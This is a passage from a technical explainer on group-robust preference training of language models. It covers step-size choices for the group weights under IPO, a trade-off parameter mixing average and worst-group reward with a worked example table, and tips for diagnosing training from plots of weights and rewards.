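The group weights and the policy change in response to each other during training, so settings that work for ordinary preference training may not work here. In the five-country test, Ramesh and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of ten and halved the weights' step size whenever the worst group's validation loss failed to improve for 4,000 iterations. The step size started at 5 × 10⁻⁷. It had to be this small because IPO's target for h at β = 0.01 is 50, so an untrained model has a loss of 2,500 on every comparison. A step size copied from a DPO run, where losses are below 1, would put all the weight on one group almost at once.

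Even stable training usually lowers the average. Ramesh and colleagues therefore suggest a trade-off parameter χ between 0 and 1. In terms of rewards, the policy maximises

(1 − χ) Σ_k μ_k a_k + χ min_k a_k,

less the KL penalty, where a_k is again the average reward of group k and the μ_k are fixed weights that sum to one, such as each group's share of users. With χ = 0 this is the ordinary weighted average, and with χ = 1 it is the group objective. The total weight on group k can never fall below (1 − χ)μ_k, so no group drops out of training entirely.

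In the example with r_1 = (1, 0) and r_2 = (0, 0.5), setting both μ_k to 0.5 gives:

| χ | Average of r_1 | Average of r_2 | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 0.43 or more | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Above 0.43, the parameter has no further effect. The adversary wants a weight of 0.29 on r_1, and once 0.5(1 − χ) falls to that level, nothing prevents it. In general, the policy is the same as the pure group policy whenever

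χ ≥ 1 − min_k( λ_k/μ_k ),

where λ_k are the worst-case weights of the pure group objective. If the worst-case weight of some group with a positive μ_k is zero, the threshold is 1 and every value of χ makes a difference. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ open. A developer can train at a few values below the threshold and choose from the resulting averages.

Plotting the weights alongside each group's average reward helps diagnose problems. If the weights swing back and forth, a smaller η or smaller policy updates should steady them. If one group's weight climbs steadily while its average reward stays flat, the policy probably can't raise that group's measured reward, perhaps because of noisy labels or a badly placed zero point. If the measured reward rises but the group's members don't prefer the new responses, the group's reward model is inaccurate, and collecting more comparisons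 from that group will help more than changing the weights.
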